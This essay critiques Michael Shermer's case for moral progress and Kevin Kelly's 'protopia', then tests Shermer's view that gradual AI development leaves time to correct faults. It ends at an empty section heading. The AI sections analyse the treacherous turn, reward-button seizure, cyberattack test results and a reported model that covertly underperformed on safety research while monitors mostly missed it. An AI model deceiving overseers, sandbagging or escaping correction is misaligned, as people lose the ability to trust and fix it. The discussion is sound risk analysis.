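# Michael Shermer on Progress, Protopia and AI Risk

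## The case for moral progress in The Moral Arc

Michael Shermer is an American science writer, the founding publisher of *Skeptic* magazine and for many years a columnist for *Scientific American*. In *The Moral Arc* (2015) he argues that people have become more moral over the past few centuries, mainly because of science and reason. He is similarly optimistic in the debate over artificial intelligence. Some researchers think that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, could end humanity, but Shermer thinks this very unlikely.

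In that debate, an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers and users intend. A tail risk is the risk of a rare event so large that it can outweigh all the ordinary events on record. Shermer's confidence about AI starts from the record of ordinary events, which he sets out at length in *The Moral Arc*.

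### What the book counts as progress

Shermer defines moral progress as "the improvement in the survival and flourishing of sentient beings" in the first chapter, *Toward a Science of Morality*, which Macmillan has posted online. Flourishing covers food, safety, shelter and social bonds. Sentient beings are those able to feel and suffer, including many animals. He measures progress by how individuals fare, rather than nations or races, because only individuals feel and because, in his reading of history, the worst abuses come when rulers sacrifice individuals for the good of a group.

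Shermer starts from survival and flourishing for an evolutionary reason. Natural selection gave every organism a drive to survive, since those without it left no descendants. He infers from this that the freedom to pursue that drive is a natural right.

For Shermer, moral progress is largely the widening of what he calls the moral sphere, the set of beings whose interests people take into account. He adapts the image from the historian William Lecky, who in 1869 described benevolence spreading from the family to the nation, to humanity and finally to animals, and from the philosopher Peter Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He calls the reasoning behind it the principle of interchangeable perspectives. On this principle, I cannot persuade you that my interests matter more than yours simply because they are mine. I need a reason you could accept from your position, and the same applies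 to tribes and nations. Someone who has accepted this reasoning for one group of outsiders will find it harder to reject it for the next.

### How the circle widens

Shermer uses the word "science" very broadly. In *Science, Reason, and Moral Progress*, an excerpt from the book, he defines science and reason together as working through a series of arguments and then confirming the conclusions by observation. This leads to moral progress partly by correcting factual mistakes. Europeans who burned women as witches believed that witches caused disease and crop failure, so burning them looked like killing a few to save many. Once people understood weather and disease better, the case for burning anyone disappeared.

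Shermer also argues that reason trains people to imagine themselves in another's place. He cites the Flynn effect, the social scientist James Flynn's finding that raw IQ scores rose about three points a decade for a century, mostly through gains on tests of abstract reasoning. Steven Pinker had suggested there might also be a "moral Flynn effect". In *Are We Becoming Morally Smarter?*, an essay for Reason magazine, Shermer says he thinks this effect is real, and that people who get better at putting dogs and rabbits into the class "mammal" also get better at putting black and white people into the class "human".

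Shermer's evidence is a set of correlations. The economist Stephen Burks and colleagues gave a thousand trainee truck drivers an abstract reasoning test and had them play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. High scorers were more likely to cooperate on the first move. The psychologist Ian Deary and colleagues found that British children with higher IQs at age ten held more antiracist and socially liberal views at thirty.

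These studies compare individuals of the same period, so they cannot show that rising scores across generations changed anyone's morals. Wesley J. Smith, writing in National Review, objected that Shermer treats the two as if one must lead to the other. The timing is also a problem, because Flynn measured gains over roughly the twentieth century, after abolitionists had largely succeeded in the Americas. Shermer would presumably reply with a suggestion he cites from Flynn and William Dickens, that the rise may have begun with the Industrial Revolution, but there are no IQ tests from that period to confirm it.

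Shermer argues that literacy and trade widen the circle of moral concern by acquainting people with strangers. He cites a 2013 experiment in which volunteers assigned to read literary fiction then did better at judging what other people were thinking. In the first chapter he warns that this research is at an early stage, but he leaves that caution out of the Reason essay. A better score on such a test also doesn't show that people behave better. On trade, he cites Montesquieu, who argued in 1748 that trading nations come to depend on one another and lose some of their prejudices. Shermer says modern studies support the link between trade and peace.

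### The moral record and the material record

Shermer counts democracy, wealth, longevity, the end of legal slavery, fewer murders and kinder manners together as moral progress. They all fit his definition because they help sentient beings survive and flourish. But wealth and longevity concern how well people live, not how they treat one another, and a country can grow richer and healthier while its government grows more cruel.

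Shermer points out that every state has now outlawed slavery, though some people still practise it. According to Our World in Data's *The rise of electoral democracy*, fewer than two dozen countries had universal voting rights in practice at the end of the Second World War, and almost 150 did by the end of the Cold War. In *The Long Arc of Moral Progress*, a talk from April 2015, Shermer said that there were almost no democracies in the mid-nineteenth century and that 118 of 196 nations were democracies by 2015. He dated the turn in opinion on same-sex marriage to 2011 and said that animal rights were only then taking off in earnest.

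The figures for material progress are more dramatic. Life expectancy in the United States rose from 47 years in 1900 to 78.9 for people born in 2010. The share of the world's population living on less than $1.25 a day halved after 1990, although Shermer adds that someone on $2.50 a day is still badly off. The homicide rate, a measure of both material and moral progress, fell from 110 per 100,000 people a year in fourteenth-century Oxford to less than 1 in mid-twentieth-century London.

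Hardly anyone would dispute that science was a cause of the material gains. Shermer credits the rise in life expectancy to sewers, clean water, vaccines, antiseptic surgery and similar advances, and he is surely right. The dispute over his thesis is about moral gains such as voting rights, where the causal evidence is much thinner, and the success of vaccines does not show that science caused those gains.

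Publishers Weekly's review of *The Moral Arc* (2014) found the data on rights and violence persuasive but complained that Shermer leaves out the destruction of ecosystems and the rising rate of extinction. This is a large omission because he defines progress by the welfare of all sentient beings.

### Democracy and war since 2015

Two of these trends have since turned. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, asks thousands of country experts to score political systems. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. The 87 is not directly comparable with Shermer's 118, because V-Dem's definition is stricter and its own count peaked at 95 in 2016. Stewart Brand's summary of the 2015 talk gives the figure of 118 without a source. Freedom House, an American organisation that uses another method,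 finds 106 electoral democracies among 195 countries, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Global freedom declined for two consecutive decades* (2026).

V-Dem's count of democracies has fallen from 95 to 87, though borderline cases mean the true number could be anywhere from 74 to 95. Fifty years ago the count was 36, so Shermer's long-term trend still clearly holds. The trend looks worse when measured by population, with 74% of people now living in autocracies, up from 50% in 2005, and the average person's level of democracy back where it was in 1978. Torture, which Shermer cites as a practice nearly every state has outlawed, has become substantially worse in 33 countries over the past decade.

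The war figures are grimmer. Uppsala University's Conflict Data Program (UCDP, 2026) recorded 65 armed conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its series began in 1946. Eight were between states, also a record, up from two in 2023. Organised violence of all kinds killed about 244,600 people. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, estimates that conflict deaths fell slightly year on year, from 249,000 to 238,000, but it also reports that the number of interstate conflicts doubled.

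Shermer's claim about war, however, concerns the share of people who die in it, which he says is lower than at any time since our species began. Uppsala's total is about 3 deaths per 100,000 people, given a world population of some 8.2 billion. That rate can be low even with a record number of conflicts, so the new figures do not refute him on his chosen measure. Whether such data can show that peace will last is a separate question.

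### Who did the work

The theologian Randal Rauser splits the book into an optimism thesis, that the world is getting better, and a secular thesis, that secular ideas and methods are the reason. Most reviewers accept much of the optimism thesis. Publishers Weekly thought Shermer was less successful in showing that a scientific worldview caused this progress.

Religion is the obvious rival to science and reason as a cause of moral progress. Shermer opens his Los Angeles Times op-ed, *The influence of science and reason on moral progress* (2015), with two preachers, the abolitionist Theodore Parker and Martin Luther King Jr. He then argues that abolitionists drew mainly on secular documents such as the American Declaration of Independence, but the Declaration says that people's rights come from their Creator. Shermer also quotes John Locke on why no one ought to harm another, and in the next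 clause Locke gives as his reason that all people are the workmanship of one maker. A Christian reviewer at Patheos partly agreed with Shermer, accepting that secular values had been powerful forces against slavery and racism.

To explain where the scientists were when King marched at Selma, Shermer told the World Science Festival that by science he meant the habit of reasoning through an argument, not people in lab coats. His example was King asking why everyone should not have the same right to vote, and he added that no holy book calls for universal suffrage. But if any well-reasoned moral argument counts as science, so does a well-reasoned sermon, which weakens the contrast with religion that the book depends on. In the same interview, Shermer dismissed Nazi eugenics as pseudoscience. If good arguments are credited to science and bad ones are blamed on something else, no historical event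 can count against science.

Law and political struggle are the other rival explanations, and Shermer concedes more to them. He writes in the op-ed that reason alone cannot secure a rights revolution, because people need laws to enforce their rights. But he argues that laws last only if people's thinking has changed, since a new government can repeal whatever an old one enacted. In *It's Getting Better All the Time*, the psychiatrist Sally Satel (2015) concluded from the same history that reason needs a lot of help, because campaigners had to repeat the arguments against slavery and the subjection of women for centuries before those arguments took hold. Recent American experience fits her view. V-Dem no longer classes the United States as a liberal democracy, and nobody attributes this to a decline in Americans' ability to think abstractly in 2025.

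Satel and the philosopher Fritz-Anton Fritzson, reviewing *The Moral Arc*, also deny that science can supply the goal. Science can tell people how to bring about flourishing, but they must first decide to value it. Shermer replies that David Hume, who first pressed the point, only asked writers to give reasons when they move from what is to what ought to be. Shermer says he has given such reasons, but Fritzson thinks he has not. Humans may be born with a moral sense, but this does not show that the sense is accurate. Fritzson notes that much of the book would stand if Shermer simply assumed his starting point.

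Rauser's own example, abortion, is harder to set aside. Shermer counts access to abortion as a widening of the circle because it extends women's rights, while an opponent of abortion sees it as a narrowing that excludes the fetus. The definition of progress cannot settle this because they disagree about who belongs in the circle.

### A trend that depends on effort

Shermer does not treat the arc as a law of nature. He calls the rights revolutions "hard-won", and he told the World Science Festival that there had been many little steps backward. He said a reversal was possible but unlikely, and asked whether anyone could imagine a country legalising slavery again. In the Reason essay, his hopes for the coming centuries depend on people continuing to apply what has worked, such as democracy, free trade and civil rights. The philosopher Allen Buchanan has written on whether the widening was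 inevitable or a historical accident, and the introduction to *Our Moral Fate*, Philip Laughlin's interview with him, describes further progress as "far from guaranteed".

Shermer sometimes omits the "if", as when he ends the op-ed by saying that it is only a matter of time before the moral community includes everyone. He also predicts in the op-ed that the death penalty will be extinct by the mid-2020s if the trend continues, but China, Iran and the United States all executed prisoners in 2025.

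If progress continues only while people work for it, as Shermer concedes, then his forecast can't simply extend the line on the graph. It must also predict whether campaigners will organise, courts will hold and voters will care, and the graph contains no information about that. Slavery is also the example most favourable to his case, since few gains are as secure as its abolition, and V-Dem's figures show others being reversed within a decade. For AI, the record gives some reason to expect that people will fix dangerous faults if enough of them take the danger seriously and work on it, but much less reason to expect a good outcome if they treat the record as grounds for not worrying.

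## Protopia in Kelly's work and in Shermer's

Shermer uses "protopia" for the kind of progress he finds in history and expects from AI. Kevin Kelly, the first executive editor of *Wired*, coined the word in 2011. He uses it for a future slightly better than the present, reached by small steps that bring new problems as well as benefits. Kelly explained the idea in a 2014 conversation that Shermer often quotes, but did not write a full description of it until July 2026.

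### New problems and new choices

Kelly introduced the word in *Protopia*, a post on his blog The Technium, as an alternative to both utopia and dystopia. He thought utopias were impossible and had never come across one he would want to live in. He considered dystopias possible but unlikely, because lawlessness doesn't last. Big gangs drive out small ones, start collecting regular payments and turn into a corrupt sort of government, so real dystopias look more like the old Soviet Union than like *Mad Max*. This is a reasonable argument against permanent chaos, but it doesn't apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to form a government.

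Kelly also wrote in the post that a protopia contains as many new problems as new benefits. If the two cancel out, it is not obvious why the world should get better at all. He gave his answer in *The Technium*, a conversation that the website Edge published in February 2014. Someone who makes the first stone hammer can use it to kill a person or to build something. Kelly is willing to treat the added power to do harm and the added power to do good as equal. But nobody had the choice before, and he counts the choice itself as "an unalloyed good", which makes the overall effect very slightly positive. For Kelly, progress is what these small gains add up to over centuries. He admits that technology sometimes eliminates older choices, but he thinks the net effect is positive, and he points out that people keep leaving the countryside for cities and seldom go back.

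In the 2026 essay, Kelly keeps this mechanism and adds examples. Ships brought shipwrecks, cheap food brought obesity, and more powerful inventions bring more powerful problems. Problems never run out because each solution creates new ones, but people's options grow. Three hundred years ago most people could be a farmer or a farmer's wife, or perhaps a blacksmith or a baker. Today people leave their farms to become drivers, chefs, mathematicians or web designers.

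Occupations are a much better example than the hammer. Someone who can become a chef as well as a farmer gains an option, and nobody else has to lose one. A killer with a hammer also gains an option, but uses it to take away all of the victim's. Kelly could answer that he has already counted the victim's loss among the harms, which the benefits balance. But then his argument requires harms and benefits to balance for every tool, and he gives no reason why they should. If one person gains the ability to kill millions, that person's extra choice would have to outweigh all the choices the victims lose. Kelly accepts in 2026 that people can reduce their options, such as by choosing war. So an added choice is a net gain only if people don't use it to destroy more choices than it added, and that has to be checked for each technology.

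In a note to *Protopian Politics and the Future of Nationalism* (2023), Shermer uses Kelly's hammer argument to explain how technical improvement turns into moral progress. But by Shermer's own measure, survival and flourishing, the option to kill someone with a hammer has no value in itself.

### One per cent a year

Kelly's surplus is tiny, but he expects it to compound. Compound growth of 1% a year multiplies the starting level by about 2.7 over one century and about 20 over three. Adding 1% of the original level each year would multiply it by only 2 and 4 over the same periods. Kelly usually speaks of one or two per cent, and compound growth of 2% a year multiplies the starting level by about 7 in a century.

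The arithmetic is correct, but the 1% is an illustration rather than a measurement. Kelly sometimes uses it to mean growth in choices and sometimes the surplus of good over bad, and he has no unit for either. He also describes a world that is 51% good and 49% bad, which is not a growth rate, since a world could stay at 51% forever. He writes that the 1 or 2% shows up in every measurement of health, safety and longevity, but on the figures Shermer uses, American life expectancy rose by a little under 0.5% a year between 1900 and 2010. Other measures, such as the share of people who can read, cannot grow past 100%. Slow gains do add up, but Kelly's curve is not data and is no basis for a forecast.

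With compound growth of 1% a year, a disaster that halved the total would erase about 70 years of growth, and one that destroyed nine-tenths of it would erase about 230. If nothing were left, there would be no recovery, because there would be nothing to compound. Kelly writes that protopia "only works if the compounding is not interrupted", and gives an asteroid strike and a nuclear world war as examples of possible interruptions. He worries less about smaller disasters, and thinks that decades of growth can make up even for terrible wars.

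### Shermer's case against utopia

Shermer took up Kelly's word in the last chapter of *The Moral Arc*, where, according to Fritzson, he makes predictions about the future and argues that people should strive for protopia instead of utopia. He developed the argument in a 2018 essay for the online magazine *Aeon*, which a Mexican university magazine published in Spanish as *La utopía es un ideal peligroso*. He argues that people differ in how they want to live, so no single society can be best for everybody. They also differ in their abilities and interests, which leads to unequal results that a utopia committed to equality cannot tolerate. His example is New Harmony, the commune Robert Owen founded in Indiana in the nineteenth century. One of its original members recalled that they had tried every form of government they could conceive of, and that the natural diversity of people had defeated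 them.

New Harmony did little harm because it had few members and no power. Shermer argues that utopians with power can become murderers by following familiar reasoning. Most people say they would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one worker instead of five. If the reward is a perfect society that lasts forever, the same reasoning seems to allow killing a million people so that five million can prosper. Shermer attributes about 94 million deaths to revolutionary Marxists and utopian communists, and 28 million to fascists. He counters the trolley reasoning with a case in which a doctor could save five patients by taking a healthy bystander's organs, and says nobody would want to live in a society where they might be that bystander.

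All this is a strong argument against imposing one plan on everyone by force, but people can hold utopian ideals without doing that. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who was wary of acting on such ideals, granted in a passage quoted in the prologue to *Utopia in the Age of Survival* that passionate advocacy of the unattainable can break down blind tradition. In *Functions of Utopia*, Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2018) found that prompting volunteers to think about a utopia strengthened their intentions to criticise and change their own society. Stronger intentions don't always lead to reform, but people have achieved reforms that many once thought unattainable, such as the abolition of slavery.

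Shermer credits abolition, universal suffrage, same-sex marriage and the other gains of *The Moral Arc* to protopian progress, because they came one small step at a time. Some of them did, but American slavery ended in a civil war. In *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?*, a collection of scientists' and writers' answers to Edge's 2015 question, the computer scientist Peter Norvig writes that the framers of the American Constitution made an error, and that over 600,000 people died to correct it with the Thirteenth Amendment. A trend can look smooth over two centuries and still include a war like that.

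### The car

Shermer answered the same question with an example he has since repeated. His first car was a 1966 Ford Mustang with power steering, power brakes and air conditioning, and every car he has owned since has been a little smarter and safer. The flying car that people imagined in the 1950s never came. When he replaced a 2010 Ford Flex with the 2014 version, the new one looked almost identical from outside but had dozens of tiny improvements. *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia* (2024), an essay for *Skeptic*, lists more than two dozen such improvements, from rack-and-pinion steering to pedestrian detection and, eventually, fully autonomous driving.

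Several items on Shermer's list, such as seat belts, air bags and catalytic converters, fix problems that cars created. That fits Kelly's cycle of problems and solutions very well, but Shermer leaves out the problems. Norvig, writing about the internal combustion engine, mentions pollution, political instability over oil and a million deaths a year. Engineers had time to make cars safer because crashes happen one at a time and leave plenty of people alive to learn from them.

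By 1966 the car had also long since settled into its basic form. Someone who had tracked the horse-drawn carriage part by part through the nineteenth century would have seen steady improvement but would not have predicted the car. Kelly makes a similar point about the Web in a passage that Shermer quotes in the 2024 essay, just before he turns to cars. Kelly looked through old magazines to see what people had expected of the Web and found that most of them, and to some extent he himself, had expected better television. They missed the real revolution, which was that users would produce most of the content. Kelly expected the next stage to differ from the Web as much as the Web differed from television. His warning against picturing the future as a slightly improved present fits poorly with the car example that follows it.

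### Description, aim and forecast

Kelly and Shermer both use "protopia" to describe the past, to name an aim and to make a forecast. Kelly describes the past when he writes that we already live in protopia, as does Shermer when he applies the word to civil rights. In 2023 Shermer treats protopia as an aim, writing that it is what people ought to strive for. The Protopian Prize, a 2026 fiction contest with Kelly among its judges, also treats it as an aim and asks writers to imagine futures that are workably better than today. Kelly makes a forecast in 2011 when he calls protopia "our destination", as does Shermer in 2015 when he writes that AI "will continue to serve us in the manner we desire and need".

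The description could be entirely right and the forecast still wrong. The aim isn't evidence for the forecast either, because people often strive for things precisely because they might not get them. In 2023 Shermer compared protopian progress to a mountaineering expedition whose climbers must keep deciding on the best route up. The comparison works well for an aim, but it is less reassuring as a forecast because climbers sometimes choose the wrong route.

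To predict future gains from past ones, Shermer would have to show that whatever produced the earlier gains is still at work, and that AI resembles earlier technologies in the ways that made those gains possible.

Kelly does offer part of such an argument. He thinks people notice the harm their inventions do and invent remedies, and that they are better at this than they realise. In 2014 he added that people can steer a technology only by using it, because prohibitions just postpone it. This at least gives a cause for continued progress, which a trend line does not. But people who steer a technology by using it discover the harm after it has begun. The method works when the early harms are visible and small enough to recover from, and Shermer's case about AI depends on AI's early harms being like this.

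### Where Kelly is more cautious

Kelly writes in 2026 that the chance of dystopia within our lifetimes is greater than zero. He calls AI the most powerful technology people have invented and expects it to "generate the greatest problems we have ever had". He also thinks dystopian visions are useful, because they remind people to track asteroids, monitor nuclear weapons and build other systems that prevent the worst outcomes.

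Even so, Kelly is not a pessimist about AI. His examples of what could interrupt progress don't include it, and he tells readers to dismiss storytellers' dystopias. Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, introduces him as someone who refuses to believe in either heaven or hell. Gilman published their conversation the week a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that the industry was gambling with people's lives. In *Swarm Intelligence* (2026), Kelly predicts that in fifty years AI will consist of vast numbers of small systems working in the background, not one giant mind. He calls the sudden collapse of such a swarm "a prime danger" and expects people to manage it imperfectly, by constant intervention.

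Kelly explains that dystopias are easy to imagine because there are millions of ways to break something and only a few ways to get it right. This supports the pessimists more than he seems to notice. If so, it applies to the world as well as to films, and things will tend to go wrong unless people keep working to prevent it.

Shermer has become more confident. In 2015 he wrote that technologies "rarely, if ever" lead to utopian or dystopian societies. In the 2024 essay he writes that they never do, and calls this a fact of history, without explaining the change. His *Aeon* essay describes several dystopias, but he blames them on ideology, not technology. He allows that AI could be dangerous, and he quotes an engineer who considers a catastrophe improbable but not impossible. But he doesn't include Kelly's condition that protopia works only if nothing interrupts it.

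Shermer ends the 2024 essay with the physicist David Deutsch, who argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can achieve anything the laws of nature allow if they have the right knowledge. Deutsch compares countless places in the universe to explosives waiting for a spark. Almost any of them would "instantly and irrevocably" start creating more knowledge if the right knowledge reached it. Shermer urges his readers to be that spark and to unleash the power of AI. Earlier in the essay, he said other people's hopes of colonising the galaxy and conquering death sounded too much like religion for his taste.

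Growth of 1% a year for a thousand years would multiply the starting level about 21,000 times, so Shermer can favor small steps and still agree with Deutsch that progress has no ceiling. The explosion is harder to reconcile with protopia, which depends on people noticing what has gone wrong and correcting it before the next step. They could not do that if the change were instant and irrevocable.

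## Whether gradual development leaves time to correct AI

Shermer's main answer to warnings about AI is that people will see trouble coming in time to stop it. He has argued this for about a decade, sometimes in the same words, while AI has changed enormously.

### What Shermer has written about AI

Shermer's *In the Year 9595* (2012) already argued that the singularity, a predicted point when machines improve faster than people can follow, was not near. In it he asked whether Watson, the IBM computer that beat two *Jeopardy!* champions, knew that it had won. His Edge answer, which mentions the Ford Mustang, followed in 2015. In March 2017 *Scientific American* ran his column *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, which he calls *Apocalypse A.I.* on his own site. *Skeptic* published a longer article that year with a more categorical title, *Why Artificial Intelligence is Not an Existential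 Threat*.

The 2024 essay in Skeptic reuses much of this material, but its main argument now appears under the heading "Why AI is Very Likely Not an Existential Threat". Shermer's account of the pace of AI also changed. In the 2017 column, he wrote that AI had developed "much slower than predicted", which left time to build in checks at each stage. In 2024, after ChatGPT, he called the acceleration of technology remarkable but said it had still left time for ethical deliberation.

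Shermer accepts that AI carries risks. He recommends a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside of the Center for AI Safety, which covers malicious use (such as engineered pathogens), races between companies or armies, accidents inside organisations, and rogue AIs. But he thinks the last of these, a loss of control over AI, is very unlikely. The paper also warns that automated warfare could escalate out of control before anyone can intervene. That warning is hard to reconcile with his confidence that there will be time to correct AI.

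Shermer took up the subject twice on his podcast in 2026. In *Are We Building a God?* (2026), he asked the journalist Robert Wright why a superintelligence would seek power, and whether extinction was realistic or science-fiction doomerism. In November he interviewed Steven Pinker, who thinks the arguments for doom deserve much more scrutiny, for *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (2026). The questions fit Shermer's earlier scepticism, but the 2024 essay remains the fullest statement of his own view.

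### Reasons about minds and designers

The 2024 essay gives seven reasons for doubt, five of which concern the minds of AIs or the people who design them. Shermer says that emotions evolved as shortcuts for brains of limited size, so nobody would need to program them into a machine. Following Pinker, he adds that an AI without evolved drives would have no urge to dominate. He quotes the science writer Michael Chorost, who thinks that an AI without feelings cannot want anything, and that one with feelings would learn right from wrong because people would punish it for bad behavior. Shermer also expects that an AI able to reason would reason its way to caring about others. The fifth objection, from Pinker, is that the doomsday story needs designers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it.

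Émile Torres, who writes about existential risk, answered the 2017 *Skeptic* article in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (2017). Torres argues that to be dangerous, a system needs only a goal that conflicts with human interests and enough power to pursue it. A heat-seeking missile needs no emotions to hit its target, and builders who destroy an ant colony to put up houses don't hate ants. This is a good reply to Chorost, though it does not show that a superintelligence would have such a goal. Pinker's claim that goals are separate from intelligence, which Torres quotes from the 2017 article, is also a problem for Shermer. If Pinker is right, an AI could be extremely good at reasoning and never come to care about anyone.

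Wright told Shermer on the podcast that deep learning, the method behind current AI, resembles evolution, because networks find solutions on their own and sometimes recreate functions that natural selection built into brains. So even if nobody would program emotions into an AI, programmers' choices may matter less than Shermer supposes.

Two of the five reasons also depend on people keeping control of AI. Punishment works only if people can still punish the AI, and Pinker's point about testing assumes that tests would reveal the fault.

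### The argument from gradual development

Shermer's other two reasons are about time. He writes that the "treacherous turn" described by the philosopher Nick Bostrom will come with warning signs, leaving people time to intervene. He also writes that if an AI developed an unforeseen motive, people could reprogram it before it got out of control. This argument, gradualism, holds only if technologies improve slowly, their faults show while they are still small, people then correct those faults, and AI resembles other technologies in all these ways.

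In 2015 the founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, made a similar argument in their answer to the Edge question. They wrote that human-level AI was not imminent, and thought it would take a generation of talented researchers, which would give the field time to work on safety and ethics. In his 2017 column, Shermer likewise wrote of having time to build fail-safe systems.

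Torres rejects the comparison with other technologies, such as cars, because AIs can help design better AIs, which could then do the same. This recursive self-improvement could make progress explosive. Torres calculates that a human brain simulated on a computer, if it ran about a million times faster than a real one, could do the work of an eight-year PhD in under five minutes. Faster thinking would not, however, speed up experiments in the physical world. Torres admits that no one knows how probable such an explosion is.

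*Skeptic* ran an opposing article, *Why We Should Be Concerned About Artificial Superintelligence* (2017), in the same issue as Shermer's piece. Its author, Matthew Graves, worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known of the pessimists Shermer criticises. Graves objected to the plan to build AI first and correct it later. His objection did not depend on rapid development, and he thought the necessary breakthroughs might be 15 or 50 years away, or more.

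One of his examples is a system that learns from rewards. While the system is weak, its best way to collect rewards is to please its trainer. Once it is strong enough, it might do better by seizing control of the reward button. Years of good behaviour would therefore give the trainer very little evidence of how the system would behave once it was strong, even if it had improved slowly.

Graves also doubts that engineers can add safety late. He cites the programming language C, whose designers chose an easy way of handling text that caused many security holes. But people have gone on using C and patching the holes, so the example shows that late correction is hard but possible. His comparison with a space probe is better, because a fault that disables the probe's antenna or the program that installs its updates leaves engineers no way to fix it.

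### How fast AI is improving

Recent tests of hacking ability count against the claim that AI improves slowly. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, became the first to beat a small, weakly defended test network run by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that by December two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded on that network.

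The conditions favoured the models, since their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. A pass-or-fail test can also make steady improvement look sudden, but this doesn't help Shermer much, because an attacker cares whether the model gets in, and eight months is not long to prepare for one that does. The institute's work does support his view that people will notice new dangers, since it was testing for this one throughout.

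Shermer's position is stronger on whether AI can build its own successor. Epoch AI, a research group, asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars of experiments. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task. As of October 2026, AI was not ready to take over this kind of research.

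It may still be speeding that research up, since a system that cannot invent a method can write code and run experiments for people who can. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, bases its forecasts mainly on an estimate that this is already happening at one lab. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that all its contributors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development down. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

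Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, assuming that it happens this century. The institute polled them in April and May, before the December hacking results, and its milestone differs slightly from the AI Futures Project's. But their forecasts are about twenty years later than the project's, far too large a gap for a difference in wording to explain.

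On this evidence, Shermer cannot assume that progress will be slow. AI has improved very quickly at some dangerous tasks, although no one has demonstrated the runaway self-improvement that Torres described. If the later forecasts are right, there would be the time he counts on, but neither they nor the early forecasts are measurements.

### Whether people will notice the faults

In his 2017 column, Shermer quoted Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman: "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" Wright's experience suggests that they might not. As a young journalist in 1983, he interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and completely missed the significance of what Hinton told him, as he recounts in his book and Fortune (2026) reported. Wright now predicts an "earthquake" in economics, politics and family life. Missing the importance of an idea is different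 from missing a fault in a machine, but his experience shows that people don't always notice what is happening, even when slow development gives them time to.

The bigger problem is that an AI might hide its faults. In what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, an AI behaves well while it is weak, because misbehaving would get it corrected, and stops behaving well once nobody can correct it. There would be no warning signs beforehand. Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which is sceptical of such stories, quotes the version in *AI 2027*, where the AI waits until "it looks like alignment was solved". Shermer may think this far-fetched, but his answer in the 2024 essay assumes that there will be warning signs. The Center for AI Safety paper that he recommends covers AIs that only appear to be under control.

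OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. This supports Shermer because the company found the fault while it was still far from catastrophic. It also weakens his case, because the fault was hidden and the monitors meant to catch it mostly missed it. Epoch AI met a milder form of the problem when the models in its test overstated their results. Epoch could check those claims against a known human result, but researchers using AI on a new problem would have nothing to compare them with.

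### Whether people can correct them in time

Schmidt's second question was whether people wouldn't then start turning the computers off. Shermer added that DeepMind had developed a "big red button" for this purpose. The button is useful only if someone is willing to press it, and a company may hesitate because stopping to fix a fault could put it behind its rivals. The paper Shermer recommends likewise warns that competition could push companies to put profits ahead of safety. Graves adds that the better a system gets at making decisions, the more its owners gain by removing people from the process.

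Correction also requires research, and the OpenAI finding is a problem here because safety research was the work its model did badly. If people rely on AI to help find and repair faults in AI, a fault in the AI they are using can delay the repair. Car makers never had this difficulty, since a car with bad brakes does not interfere with the engineer redesigning them.

Governments and companies have begun to build checks on AI. In December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Shermer predicts this kind of response, and it supports his claim that people act on risks they can see. But agreeing to hire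 auditors does not mean that any audit has taken place, and OpenAI built both Astra models before the deadline for hiring them. The companies must also hire the auditors a month before the standards are due.

Shermer's argument depends on whether correction moves faster than development, and a technology can improve in small steps but still too quickly for people to check it. If the AI Futures Project is right, the new standards will be less than a year old when AI can replace the best human AI researchers. If the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are closer to the truth, regulators may have two decades to find out which checks work.

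## What a record of progress says about rare catastrophes

Shermer makes three further arguments about the odds of an AI catastrophe rather than the speed of AI. In his 2017 column, he cited "the zero percent historical success rate of apocalyptic predictions". He also argued that doom requires a long series of events, any one of which might fail to happen. He took these events from Alan Winfield, a professor of electrical engineering in Bristol: people would have to build an AI equal to a human, the AI would have to understand fully how it works, improve itself into a superintelligence and start consuming resources, and people would have to fail to switch it off. The 2024 essay in Skeptic repeats Winfield's list and adds a case against the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on those who say a possible great harm will not happen.

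Torres criticised Shermer by name in 2017 but did not address the zero percent claim or Winfield's list. The best objections to both come from people who study rare disasters in general or argue against Pinker, whose reasoning is much like Shermer's.

### The zero percent success rate

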